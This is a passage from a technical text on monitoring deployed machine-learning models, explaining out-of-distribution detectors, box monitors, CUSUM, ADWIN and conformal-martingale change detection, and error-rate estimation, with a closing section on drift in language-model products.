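The monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value is outside its limits. This doesn't require the values to follow a normal distribution, and the monitor accepts every training example by construction. The check is also quick to compute.

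However, a box ignores correlations between features. If both features in the distance example range from −3 to 3 over the training data, the image at (2, −2) is well inside the box. Cheng and colleagues describe a refinement that clusters the training data and draws a separate, tighter box around each cluster. Another method records only which neurons are on or off, and flags a pattern that differs from every recorded pattern in more than a set number of neurons.

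A box must include every example used to fit it, so a few outliers can make it much too large. Guérin and colleagues found that training images the network misclassified were often such outliers. Their network misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images. Leaving out misclassified images when fitting box monitors takes almost no extra work, and it raised the average share of errors detected slightly, from 75% to 77%. Average precision, the share of alarms that coincided with an error, stayed at 68%.

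### Telling an odd world from an odd model

A score computed from the model's internals changes when the model changes. After developers retrain the runway finder, an image that used to score as familiar can score as unfamiliar. An engineer therefore can't tell from such an alarm alone whether something is unusual about the environment or the model.

Hodge and colleagues describe three traffic signs that could cause trouble for a car designed for Europe. The first is Chinese, so it is outside the operational design domain (ODD). The second is European but so rare that the training data hardly include it. The third is in the training data, but the network failed to learn it because of how developers set up the training. All three could produce low confidence or unusual features, but only the first suggests that the car is outside its ODD.

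A brightness limit avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't use the model. An alarm means the image is brighter or darker than nearly all the training images, although a camera fault could still be the cause. Reconstruction error is more ambiguous, since the autoencoder is itself a trained model with its own gaps. However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that without looking at the model, it is hard to predict which inputs it will get wrong. A team that wants both kinds of information can log an input score and an internal score for the same image.

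### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD monitor that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones, to test their view that OOD detection is a poor substitute for catching wrong answers. They could do this because they had mixed the images themselves and knew which were unfamiliar.

The experiments used three collections of small images as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network fail. Testing each pairing with two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

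Even the perfect OOD monitor missed many errors, because the networks also misclassified familiar images. In at least half of the 18 scenarios with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the errors. It did worse on the altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct answers. Those rejections add to the availability cost, the share of all cases in which the monitor rejected a correct answer.

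These figures may understate the problem, because they depend on how common unfamiliar images are in the test. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If half of all images show new classes, a perfect OOD monitor catches about 95% of the errors. If only one image in a hundred shows a new class, the monitor catches about 17%, because most of the errors are then on familiar images. The second mix is probably closer to what most deployed systems encounter.

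Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the goal. A box monitor, for example, caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor from an OOD ranking could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. They chose the thresholds with knowledge of the test data, so the monitors would probably do worse in deployment.

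### Monitoring safety directly

A wrong answer from one component doesn't always endanger the whole system, and neither does an unfamiliar input. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, show this with a simulated cart that has to keep a pole balanced upright. The system is safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole's angle $\theta$ stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart's position $p$ stays within 2.4 units of the centre. They measure the margin of safety as

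$$\rho = \min_{\text{20 steps}} \min\left(12 - |\theta|,\; 2.4 - |p|\right)$$

which is positive only if the cart and pole stay within both limits throughout.

Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network to control the cart, then varied gravity, the pole's length and its mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. The controller performed well on average when the mass changed, but worse under stronger gravity and with some pole lengths. In many settings the motion became very unlikely relative to the training data while the margin stayed high, so an OOD monitor would have raised many alarms when the cart was in no danger.

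Their alternative predicts the margin itself. From the last five states of a vehicle, a trained model predicts the next five, and the monitor calculates the margin from those. It raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error. The monitor keeps adjusting this allowance by a method called adaptive conformal prediction:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

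Here $\delta$ is the target rate at which errors exceed the allowance, $\delta_t$ is the working rate at step $t$, and $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.005. Each error above the allowance lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which increases the allowance, and each acceptable error raises the rate by 0.0005. They also retrained the prediction model on cases it had predicted badly.

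The tests of the monitor used a simulated small car driving through corridors and a simulated race car among other vehicles. In the table, recall is the share of collisions (or breaches of the minimum distance) that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The monitor could give at most five steps of warning.

| Unfamiliar condition | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Warning (steps) |
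|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the car's 21 laser range readings missing | Prediction alone | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| Same | Full method | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.8 |
| Up to five other vehicles instead of one | Prediction alone | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
| Same | Full method | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.9 |

The full method predicted nearly all the collisions, but about 40% of its alarms on the race track were false, meaning no breach of the safety distance followed. Its guarantee also holds only on average over time. With these settings, the true margin is guaranteed to be within the allowance at least 79.5% of the time over 200 steps, and close to 90% of the time only over thousands of steps. The failures can cluster in difficult places, such as the sharp corners where Lin and colleagues saw sudden drops in performance.

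A bigger limitation is that the monitor needs error-free information about the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles. That requirement is reasonable for testing a controller, but it leaves out the problem many perception monitors are supposed to solve. A runway finder estimates an aircraft's position, so designers can't assume its monitor already has the exact position.

Lin and colleagues designed the monitor as a guard, but the badly predicted cases it saves for retraining can also help detect a change in operating conditions. For the corridor car, they saved any case whose prediction error was above a threshold that 20% of familiar cases exceed. With heavy noise in the laser readings, 44% of cases exceeded it. That increase is evidence of a changed environment or a faulty sensor, whether or not the car hit anything.

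### Whether OOD scores detect unfamiliar inputs at all

Li and colleagues object on different grounds from Guérin and colleagues. They accept that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be worthwhile, but argue that the usual scores do not measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Low confidence shows that the classifier did not strongly favor any one of its known labels. A large feature distance shows that the input has unusual values on features the network happened to learn.

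To measure the limits of feature-based scores, researchers trained a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the features of ImageNet models. The classifier had examples of both, which a real monitor wouldn't have, so its errors give a rough lower limit on the errors of any score based on the same features. It still couldn't fully separate the harder sets.

They also found that many features only add noise. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

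The common remedies have similar problems:

- Adding an "anything else" class: Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
- Training for low confidence on unfamiliar examples: this improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but reduced the network's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.
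- Measuring uncertainty about the model's parameters: this uncertainty shrinks as familiar training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs are still possible.

The evidence against OOD monitoring is strongest for new classes of object, which are the hardest case for a classifier that has never needed to recognise them. It is weaker against OOD monitoring in general, because a monitor can detect a blurred lens or a dark image from simple image properties, without using the classifier.

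### Evidence from inputs handled correctly

Guérin and colleagues' objection matters less when the monitor is used as an instrument, because an instrument can also use unfamiliar inputs that the model handled correctly. Suppose the runway finder is right on 40 approaches over snow, which no training image contained. A guard would not have needed to reject any of them, but they still contradict the assumption that the training runways resemble those encountered in use. Hodge and colleagues say that a system should log any evidence that would invalidate its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe enough to use. The system should therefore log the 40 approaches if its safety case relies on that assumption.

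The correct answers also provide less reassurance than they may appear to. Forty successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 7%. The results apply only to the current network, and its replacement may have a different model scope and fail over snow.

This reply works only if the score responds to the environment, and the criticism from Li and colleagues applies to instruments too. They point out that developers design and train networks to give the same answer despite changes in position, lighting or style. The better a network does this, the less its output reveals about such changes. Confidence is therefore a poor way to discover that the light at an airport is unusual. Image properties or a separately trained feature extractor would probably work better, although they will also flag many differences that don't matter to the task.

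### What familiar data cannot guarantee

A perfect score for every kind of unfamiliar input may not exist. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied when an algorithm that trains only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They consider a set of possible environments, each with its own familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Let $A(S)$ be the rule that an algorithm learns from $n$ familiar examples $S$, and let $R_D(h)$ be the average loss of a rule $h$ in environment $D$. Detection is learnable if

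$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_h R_D(h)\right] \leq \epsilon(n)$$

for every environment in the set, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In other words, a single algorithm must approach the best achievable result in all of the environments.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the set includes every environment, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, slightly hazy images may occur in both distributions. The best rule accepts hazy images if unfamiliar inputs are rare and rejects them if unfamiliar inputs are common. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they can't show which rule is better.

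Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even for environments without overlap, under mild conditions on the rules that the algorithm can choose from. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches the same conclusion without those conditions. Any finite training set is consistent with many environments. An image just outside the range of the examples is unfamiliar in some of these environments, but in others it is a familiar image that hasn't come up yet.

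They also show that if a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in all environments without overlap. For $\alpha = 0.1$ this bound is 9%, while a monitor that accepts everything has an error of 10%, so in the worst case the training data are almost useless for detection.

Further assumptions about the unfamiliar data make guarantees possible. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance $r$ from every familiar one, a monitor that accepts only inputs within $r$ of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar one. It will flag some familiar inputs at first, but fewer as the training set grows. If the familiar data also lie within a region of known size, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many examples are enough.

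This is a nearest-neighbour monitor with threshold $r$, so an engineer who sets $r$ is in effect guessing the size of the gap, and familiar data can't confirm the guess. The gap may also vanish in the features the monitor uses, as it nearly did between cats and dogs.

Fang and colleagues reach a similar positive result for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in both content and style, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, proves comparable impossibility results for the AUROC. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a monitor's threshold isn't the source of the problem either.

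These theorems show that a claim to detect "anything unfamiliar" needs an assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. That assumption belongs in the register with the design's other assumptions. The theorems concern guarantees over very wide sets of environments, so they don't show that a particular monitor will fail at a particular airport.

### Benchmark results

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often do better than the theory implies because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. When the gap is small, detectors do much worse. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with ImageNet as the familiar data. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence, energy and two related scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average. On one set of striped textures,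 the scores did about as well as chance.

The results for text were worse still. A language model was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset at classifying whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs from two other datasets, the miss rates were above 95% and 92%, about the same as for a random score. But one of those datasets poses the same task as the original, so the model may have answered many of its questions correctly. If so, the misses would matter less for a monitor meant to prevent wrong answers than for one meant to discover that the environment differs from the design.

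Detection improves slowly as models get larger. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a vision network pre-trained on internet-scale data. Even with its features, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest set. The scores available to a real monitor did worse.

Benchmark rankings also transfer poorly. Ferreira and colleagues report that the best method and the best layer to monitor vary between datasets, and that an earlier comparison found disappointing results for several methods that had done well in their original papers. A developer therefore has to test candidate scores on the system's own task. For the runway finder, the tests could include blurred lenses, snow and runways beside the sea. Tuning the monitor on some of these conditions and keeping the others for a final test gives some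 idea of how it responds to a condition nobody planned for.

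## Detecting a lasting change across many inputs

Suppose an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor scores each runway approach, and only 1% of familiar approaches score above a certain level. At 1,000 approaches a day, about ten will exceed that level daily even if the environment hasn't changed, so one such score is weak evidence of a change. A run of milder scores can be much stronger evidence. If the environment hasn't changed and approaches are independent, the chance that the next ten will all score in the range of the strangest 10% of familiar approaches is one in ten billion.

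A change detector is a statistical test for a lasting shift in a stream of inputs or scores. It can find shifts that cannot be seen in any single input, such as an increase in the number of pedestrians.

In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) argue that one wrong prediction rarely causes an accident in industry, because engineers design systems without single points of failure. They consider a model that stays wrong for some time more dangerous, because its errors are more likely to coincide with another fault. They developed checks for blur and bad lighting in single photographs of welds at a Renault plant. In an independent evaluation, the checks caught at least 90% of the clearly altered images, but 21% to 32% of the alarms were false alarms on images that were normal or only slightly altered. They proposed adding a check over a window of recent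 inputs but had no results for it yet.

### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Whole images have too many dimensions for most such tests, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, first reduced each image to a short list of features. One version of their procedure works as follows:

1. Compute $K$ features for every image in a reference batch and a new batch.
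2. For each feature, find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, $Z = \sup_z |F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|$. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
3. Convert each gap to a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

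With ten features and $\alpha = 0.05$, one p-value must fall below 0.005. If the reference batch is very large, this requires a gap of about 0.17 for 100 new images, but only 0.017 for 10,000.

Rabanser and colleagues simulated many shifts in two collections of small images, including noise, rotation and the removal of one class. The best features overall were the probabilities that an ordinary classifier assigned to its classes. With these features, the test detected the following shares of shifts:

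| Strength of shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A large batch can also reveal differences too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. When they checked whether the shift was harmful, they classed it as harmless.

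A two-sample test is designed for a single use. If engineers repeat an independent test every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%, even if the environment never changes. They can divide the 5% among all the tests, but this makes each test less sensitive. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) found in simulations that such corrections were valid but much less sensitive than methods designed for continuous monitoring.

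Later detectors process inputs as they arrive. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents one for robots that limits the chance of an alert when there is no shift. The detector found shifts up to 11 times faster than earlier methods. In a task where a robot steers by its camera, it raised an alert before the robot failed.

### Cumulative sums

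The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a simple way to accumulate evidence. Suppose engineers rescale the OOD scores so that familiar approaches have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After each score $x_t$, the detector updates a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the total tend to fall while scores are ordinary, and the total never drops below zero. With $k = 0.5$, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 0.8, none of them remarkable alone, produce totals of 0.7, 1.1, 2.0 and 2.3.

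Two quantities describe a change detector's performance. The average run length to false alarm is the average number of inputs before an alarm when no change has happened. The detection delay is the number of inputs between a change and the alarm. A higher threshold increases both. The table gives approximate values for independent, normally distributed scores with $k = 0.5$:

| Threshold $h$ | Average run length to false alarm | Average delay if scores rise by 1 | Average delay if scores rise by 0.5 |
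|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 38 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 | 84 |

At 1,000 approaches a day, a threshold of 5 causes about one false alarm a day and a threshold of 8 causes about one every 19 days. For the larger shift, a threshold of 8 delays detection by only six approaches. It is probably the better choice unless those six approaches are very dangerous or staff can easily review an alarm a day.

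These figures assume that the distribution of the scores is known. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticises standard CUSUM for its strong assumptions about the distributions before and after the change. If scores on familiar inputs have more extreme values than a normal distribution does, the real run length may be much shorter than the one in the table.

### Adaptive windows

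Another approach compares a window of recent scores with older ones. A short window reacts quickly but misses small changes, while a long one dilutes a recent change with old data. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, adjusts the window's length automatically.

ADWIN keeps a window of $n$ recent scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It considers ways to split the window into an older part of $n_0$ scores and a newer part of $n_1$. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

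$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1},$$

it discards older scores and reports a change. Here $\delta$ limits the chance of a false cut at each step.

With $\delta = 0.01$ and a window of 1,000 scores, the average of the newest 200 must differ from the average of the other 800 by about 0.20 to trigger a cut. If the window has grown to 10,000 scores, a difference of 0.055 between its two halves is enough. ADWIN becomes more sensitive to small changes during a long stable period. After a cut, the start of the remaining window gives a rough date for the change, which an engineer can compare with weather records or software updates. Some teams retrain after a cut.

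The limit $\delta$ applies to each step separately, so false cuts can still accumulate over months of operation. ADWIN also tracks only the average, so it does not detect scores becoming more variable if their average stays the same.

### From p-values to a test martingale

A conformal test martingale tests whether a stream of observations as a whole still follows the same process. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes this from testing whether one observation is unusual. The martingale doesn't assume a normal distribution, and it can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

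The first step is to turn each OOD score $s_t$ into a conformal p-value, which is its rank among all the scores so far:

$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i \leq t: s_i > s_t\} + u_t\,\#\{i \leq t: s_i = s_t\}}{t}$$

The random number $u_t$, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If a score is about the tenth highest of 1,000, its p-value is about 0.01. When nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

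The detector starts with $M_0 = 1$ and multiplies by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ for each new p-value. A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, so three in a row give

$$1 \times 5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125.$$

If the alarm level is 100, the detector raises an alarm at the third input. Statisticians compare the product to the wealth of a gambler who bets that p-values will be small. A p-value below 0.25 increases the wealth and a higher one reduces it, by half at most. The bet is fair because the average factor is exactly 1 when nothing has changed:

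$$\int_0^1 \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}}\,dp = 1$$

If a gambler makes only fair bets, the probability that their wealth ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$ (Ville's inequality). Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

Mildly strange inputs can also raise an alarm if there are enough of them. A p-value of 0.1 gives a factor of about 1.58, so ten in a row bring the product to 98, and an eleventh brings it to 154. A single input could raise the alarm from a starting value of 1 only if its p-value were at most 0.000025, or one in 40,000.

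The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent inputs from one unchanging distribution meet this requirement. An alarm is evidence that the data are not exchangeable, which can happen without a lasting change.

The detector can also miss real changes. In a long spell of ideal weather, most p-values may be high, so the product will shrink even though the mix of conditions has changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore bets on both high and low p-values. Changing the bets doesn't help if the p-values stay evenly distributed, and *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that this can happen after a drastic change in the data, even when the score uses full knowledge of the distribution before the change. Logging two quite different scores reduces this risk, because a change that doesn't affect one score's p-values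 may affect the other's.

### Changes that come late

The product tends to shrink while nothing changes, typically to around $10^{-84}$ after 1,000 ordinary inputs. If a change then produces p-values of 0.1, it takes about 430 of them for the product to reach 100, compared with 11 if the change had come at the start. In practice it may take more, because the new inputs join the reference set and gradually start to look ordinary.

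One remedy is to restart the bet whenever the wealth falls below 1:

$$C_t = \max(1,\, C_{t-1}) \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p_t}}$$

This is a CUSUM in multiplicative form. It no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but the average number of inputs before a false alarm is at least as large as the alarm level. At 1,000 approaches a day, a level of 100,000 allows on average at most one false alarm per 100 days. Raising the level from 100 to 100,000 makes this guaranteed average a thousand times longer, but if each input has a p-value of 0.1, the number of inputs needed to raise an alarm only increases from 11 to 26.

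*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to keep the stronger guarantee. The method starts a new martingale at every input and divides the initial stake of 1 among them. For example, the martingale that starts at input $k$ could receive $1/(k(k+1))$, since these stakes add up to 1. After 1,000 ordinary inputs, a newly started martingale would need about 41 p-values of 0.1, instead of 430, to bring the total to 100. In the paper's simulations, the method shortened the delay more when the change came later, by a factor of up to about 350.

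They also warn against relying on the average run length alone, because a detector that often raises a false alarm in its first hour can still have a long average if it otherwise runs for years without one. Their restarted detectors avoid this, since the chance of a false alarm in the first $m$ inputs is at most $m/\gamma$ for a guaranteed run length of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 100{,}000$, the chance is at most 1% over the first 1,000 inputs.

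### Frames from the same trip

Consecutive frames from a camera aren't exchangeable, because each closely resembles the last. Koutsoukos notes in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that this makes the martingale grow continuously even when the inputs come from the training distribution. His simulated car took 20 frames a second. If it drives down a slightly unusual street for ten seconds, the monitor may receive 200 p-values near 0.1. The martingale would pass 100 after 11 frames, or about half a second, although the car has encountered only one unusual street.

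Koutsoukos describes two remedies:

- Use a short sliding window, so the evidence can't grow indefinitely. This assumes that frames arrive much faster than the scene changes, and that they differ mainly by random noise. The p-values still aren't guaranteed to be independent, so the 1% bound doesn't apply and engineers have to set the threshold by experiment.
- For each frame, use an autoencoder that generates several varied reconstructions, and calculate a p-value for each. The martingale then tests one frame at a time, and a CUSUM tracks the results over time. The reconstructions are exchangeable, but successive frames are still related, so this threshold also needs testing.

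Both remedies suit a guard that has to respond within seconds. To study the environment over months, it is simpler to keep one number per trip, such as the median score, and compare it with those of earlier trips. An unusual street then counts once, however slowly the car drives down it. Trips on the same day can still share weather, so for some conditions it may be better to keep one number per airport per day.

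Longer cycles also break exchangeability. If the reference data cover only summer, the detector may raise an alarm every autumn. The alarm is correct, because the distribution has changed, but the engineers learn only that their reference data didn't include autumn.

### Separating a local oddity from a general change

A fleet supplies independent trips faster than a single vehicle, and it allows comparisons between locations and between vehicles. Suppose a company keeps a separate martingale for each of 50 airports. If only one rises, the cause is probably local, such as new lights beside the runway. If all 50 rise in the same week, a software update is a more likely cause. Separate records for each aircraft can also reveal a faulty camera, which would raise that aircraft's scores wherever it lands.

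With 50 detectors, the company also has 50 chances of a false alarm. If each has an alarm level of 100, the chance that at least one ever raises a false alarm could be as high as 50%. Raising each level to 5,000 brings the overall limit back to 1%.

The company can also combine the 50 values. If the airports' scores are independent when nothing has changed, both the average and the product of the martingales are themselves martingales, so an alarm level of 100 again limits false alarms to 1%. The average and the product detect different patterns:

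| Values at the 50 airports | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| One at 6,000, the others at 0.5 | 120 (alarm) | Nearly 0 |
| All at 1.2 | 1.2 | About 9,100 (alarm) |

The average responds to a strong change at one airport, while the product responds to a change across many airports that is too weak to detect at any single one. But the product also multiplies any error the airports share. For example, if one weather front passes over 20 airports, the product counts it as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

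### Harmful and harmless changes

A change in the inputs may not increase the error rate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and evaluated it on photographs from another. Their test detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. A team that retrained after every such alarm would waste much of its effort.

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore track the error rate directly. Their test needs the correct answers for some inputs, although these may arrive late. For the runway finder, they could come from comparing its output with an accurate satellite track after landing. The test raises an alarm when

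$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $U$ is an upper confidence bound on the original error rate, $L_t$ is a lower bound on the error rate in use, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the largest acceptable increase. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so engineers can check it after every approach. A false alarm here means one raised when the increase in the error rate is within the tolerance.

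Suppose the runway finder was wrong on 5% of 1,000 test approaches. Adding a margin of 2.5 percentage points for sampling error gives $U = 7.5\%$. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the error rate in use is above 12.5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on altered handwritten digits. Only moving the digit within the image consistently did harm, although to a person it looks like one of the mildest alterations. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently reduced performance beyond the tolerance. A person could easily have misjudged by eye which of these changes were harmful.

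They also found that conformal martingales were poor at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones, even when the scores used correct answers. The martingales behaved similarly during slow drifts, whether harmful or harmless. When a harmful shift was present from the first input, the martingales didn't grow at all, because they compared the shifted data only with itself. A reference set from before deployment avoids this last problem.

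Other evidence is more favourable to martingales. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposed using them to decide when to retrain a model, and reported that they grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most. Prinster and colleagues compared martingales with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas on harmful shifts in three datasets. The martingales took 116 to 190 inputs on average to raise an alarm, while the other method took 537 to 803. Both methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

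The martingales were faster partly because they only have to show that something changed, while an alarm from Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also supports a claim about how much worse the model has become. Large increases in average loss are easier to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected detection delay falls as the increase grows.

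### Estimating the error rate with few labels or none

Correct answers are often expensive to obtain, so several methods estimate the error rate from unlabelled inputs. Importance weighting takes labelled reference data and gives more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of clear images and 20% of hazy ones. If 10% of the reference images are hazy, the model's error rate on the reference data is 3.8%. If 40% of the images in use are hazy, the estimate rises to 9.2%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers, $p(y \mid x)$, hasn't changed.

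A simpler estimate uses the model's confidence. If its average confidence is 92%, the estimated error rate is 8%. But models are often overconfident, and recent methods try to correct for this in different ways:

- Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the confidence separately for each class, because overconfidence can be worse when some classes are rare.
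- *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, and measures how closely the original model agrees with the result. This helps when the original model is confidently wrong, unless the general-purpose model makes the same mistakes.
- *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the label proportions in the training data as a reference. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. That could reveal a severe failure, but not a rise from 5% to 10%. The reference could also mislead if the true proportions have changed.

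A few correct answers can remove much of the uncertainty. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label the unlabelled inputs, then use a small sample of correct answers to measure how much those labels distort the estimated error rate. Suppose the two models disagree on 8% of unlabelled images. In the labelled sample, they disagree on 6%, but the monitored model is wrong on 9%. The corrected estimate of its error rate is $8 + (9 - 6) = 11\%$. This estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, though it is then less precise.

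Zhang and colleagues tested this by gradually adding noise to images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true average error passed the acceptable limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, a modest improvement over a monitor that used only the labelled images, which raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor from 2025 never raised an alarm. The settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is far too high for many safety systems.

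### When the inputs stay the same

Label-free methods cannot detect a change that affects only the correct answers. Suppose a city changes the meaning of a road marking, so that cars must stop where they could previously drive on. The marking appears in 5% of images and looks the same as before. A model that was wrong on 2% of all images is now wrong on nearly every image with the marking, so its overall error rate rises to about 7%.

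This is a strict concept shift, so detectors that use only the images or the model's confidence can't detect it. Importance weighting doesn't help either. No kind of image has become more common, so every image keeps its old weight and the estimate remains 2%.

Prinster and colleagues demonstrated this with data from a survey of medical spending. They ran two martingales in parallel. One used only the inputs. The other also used the correct answers, and reweighted the reference data to allow for mild changes in the inputs. The combination of results suggested what had happened:

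| Input-only martingale | Martingale with correct answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays low | The inputs changed, but reweighting was enough |
| Rises | Raises an alarm | The inputs changed too much for reweighting |
| Stays low | Raises an alarm | The relation between inputs and correct answers changed |

The last row is less certain than it looks, because the input-only martingale may also stay low if its score doesn't respond to a change in the inputs. The score Prinster and colleagues used, the distance to the nearest familiar example, could miss a change in the proportions of familiar inputs.

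In the road-marking example, even a small labelled sample would reveal the problem. If people check 100 random images a day, they should find about 48 errors in a week instead of 14. The sample has to be random, because the affected images look ordinary and a reviewer who checked only the monitor's alarms would rarely see them.

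## Finding unplanned uses of language models

The runway finder has one task, four written conditions and 6,410 training images that its developers can inspect. But people use a single general-purpose language model to debug code, plan weddings and draft legal letters, so there is no narrow operational design domain (ODD) for a monitor to check inputs against.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors have a similar problem. Developers train language models on a large part of the public web, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs as blurry for these models. Developers also often don't disclose exactly what data they used, and a company that builds a product on another company's model can't measure how far an input is from training data it has never seen.

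A model's operating environment includes the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls and the other software it works with, as well as the user's messages. An assistant that books meetings may start failing because the calendar software changed, even though users make the same requests as before.

### Stand-ins for an operating domain

Developers of a language-model product still make assumptions about its use, and they can write these down. For an assistant that helps with office documents, the register might include the following entries, with invented figures:

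| Assumption | What to record | Sign that it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People mainly create and edit documents | Purpose of each conversation | Over 10% have another purpose |
| 95% of requests are in English, Spanish or French | Language of each request | The share falls to 85% |
| The search tool nearly always finds a document | Errors and empty results | Empty results double in a week |
| Most tasks take fewer than ten messages | Messages per task | The median rises from 4 to 12 |

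Another common assumption is that the test set resembles real use. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft checks this assumption for an assistant in its office software without letting developers read users' requests. Inside the protected system, a language model labels each request on 21 attributes, including purpose, subject, language and length, and only the labels leave the system.

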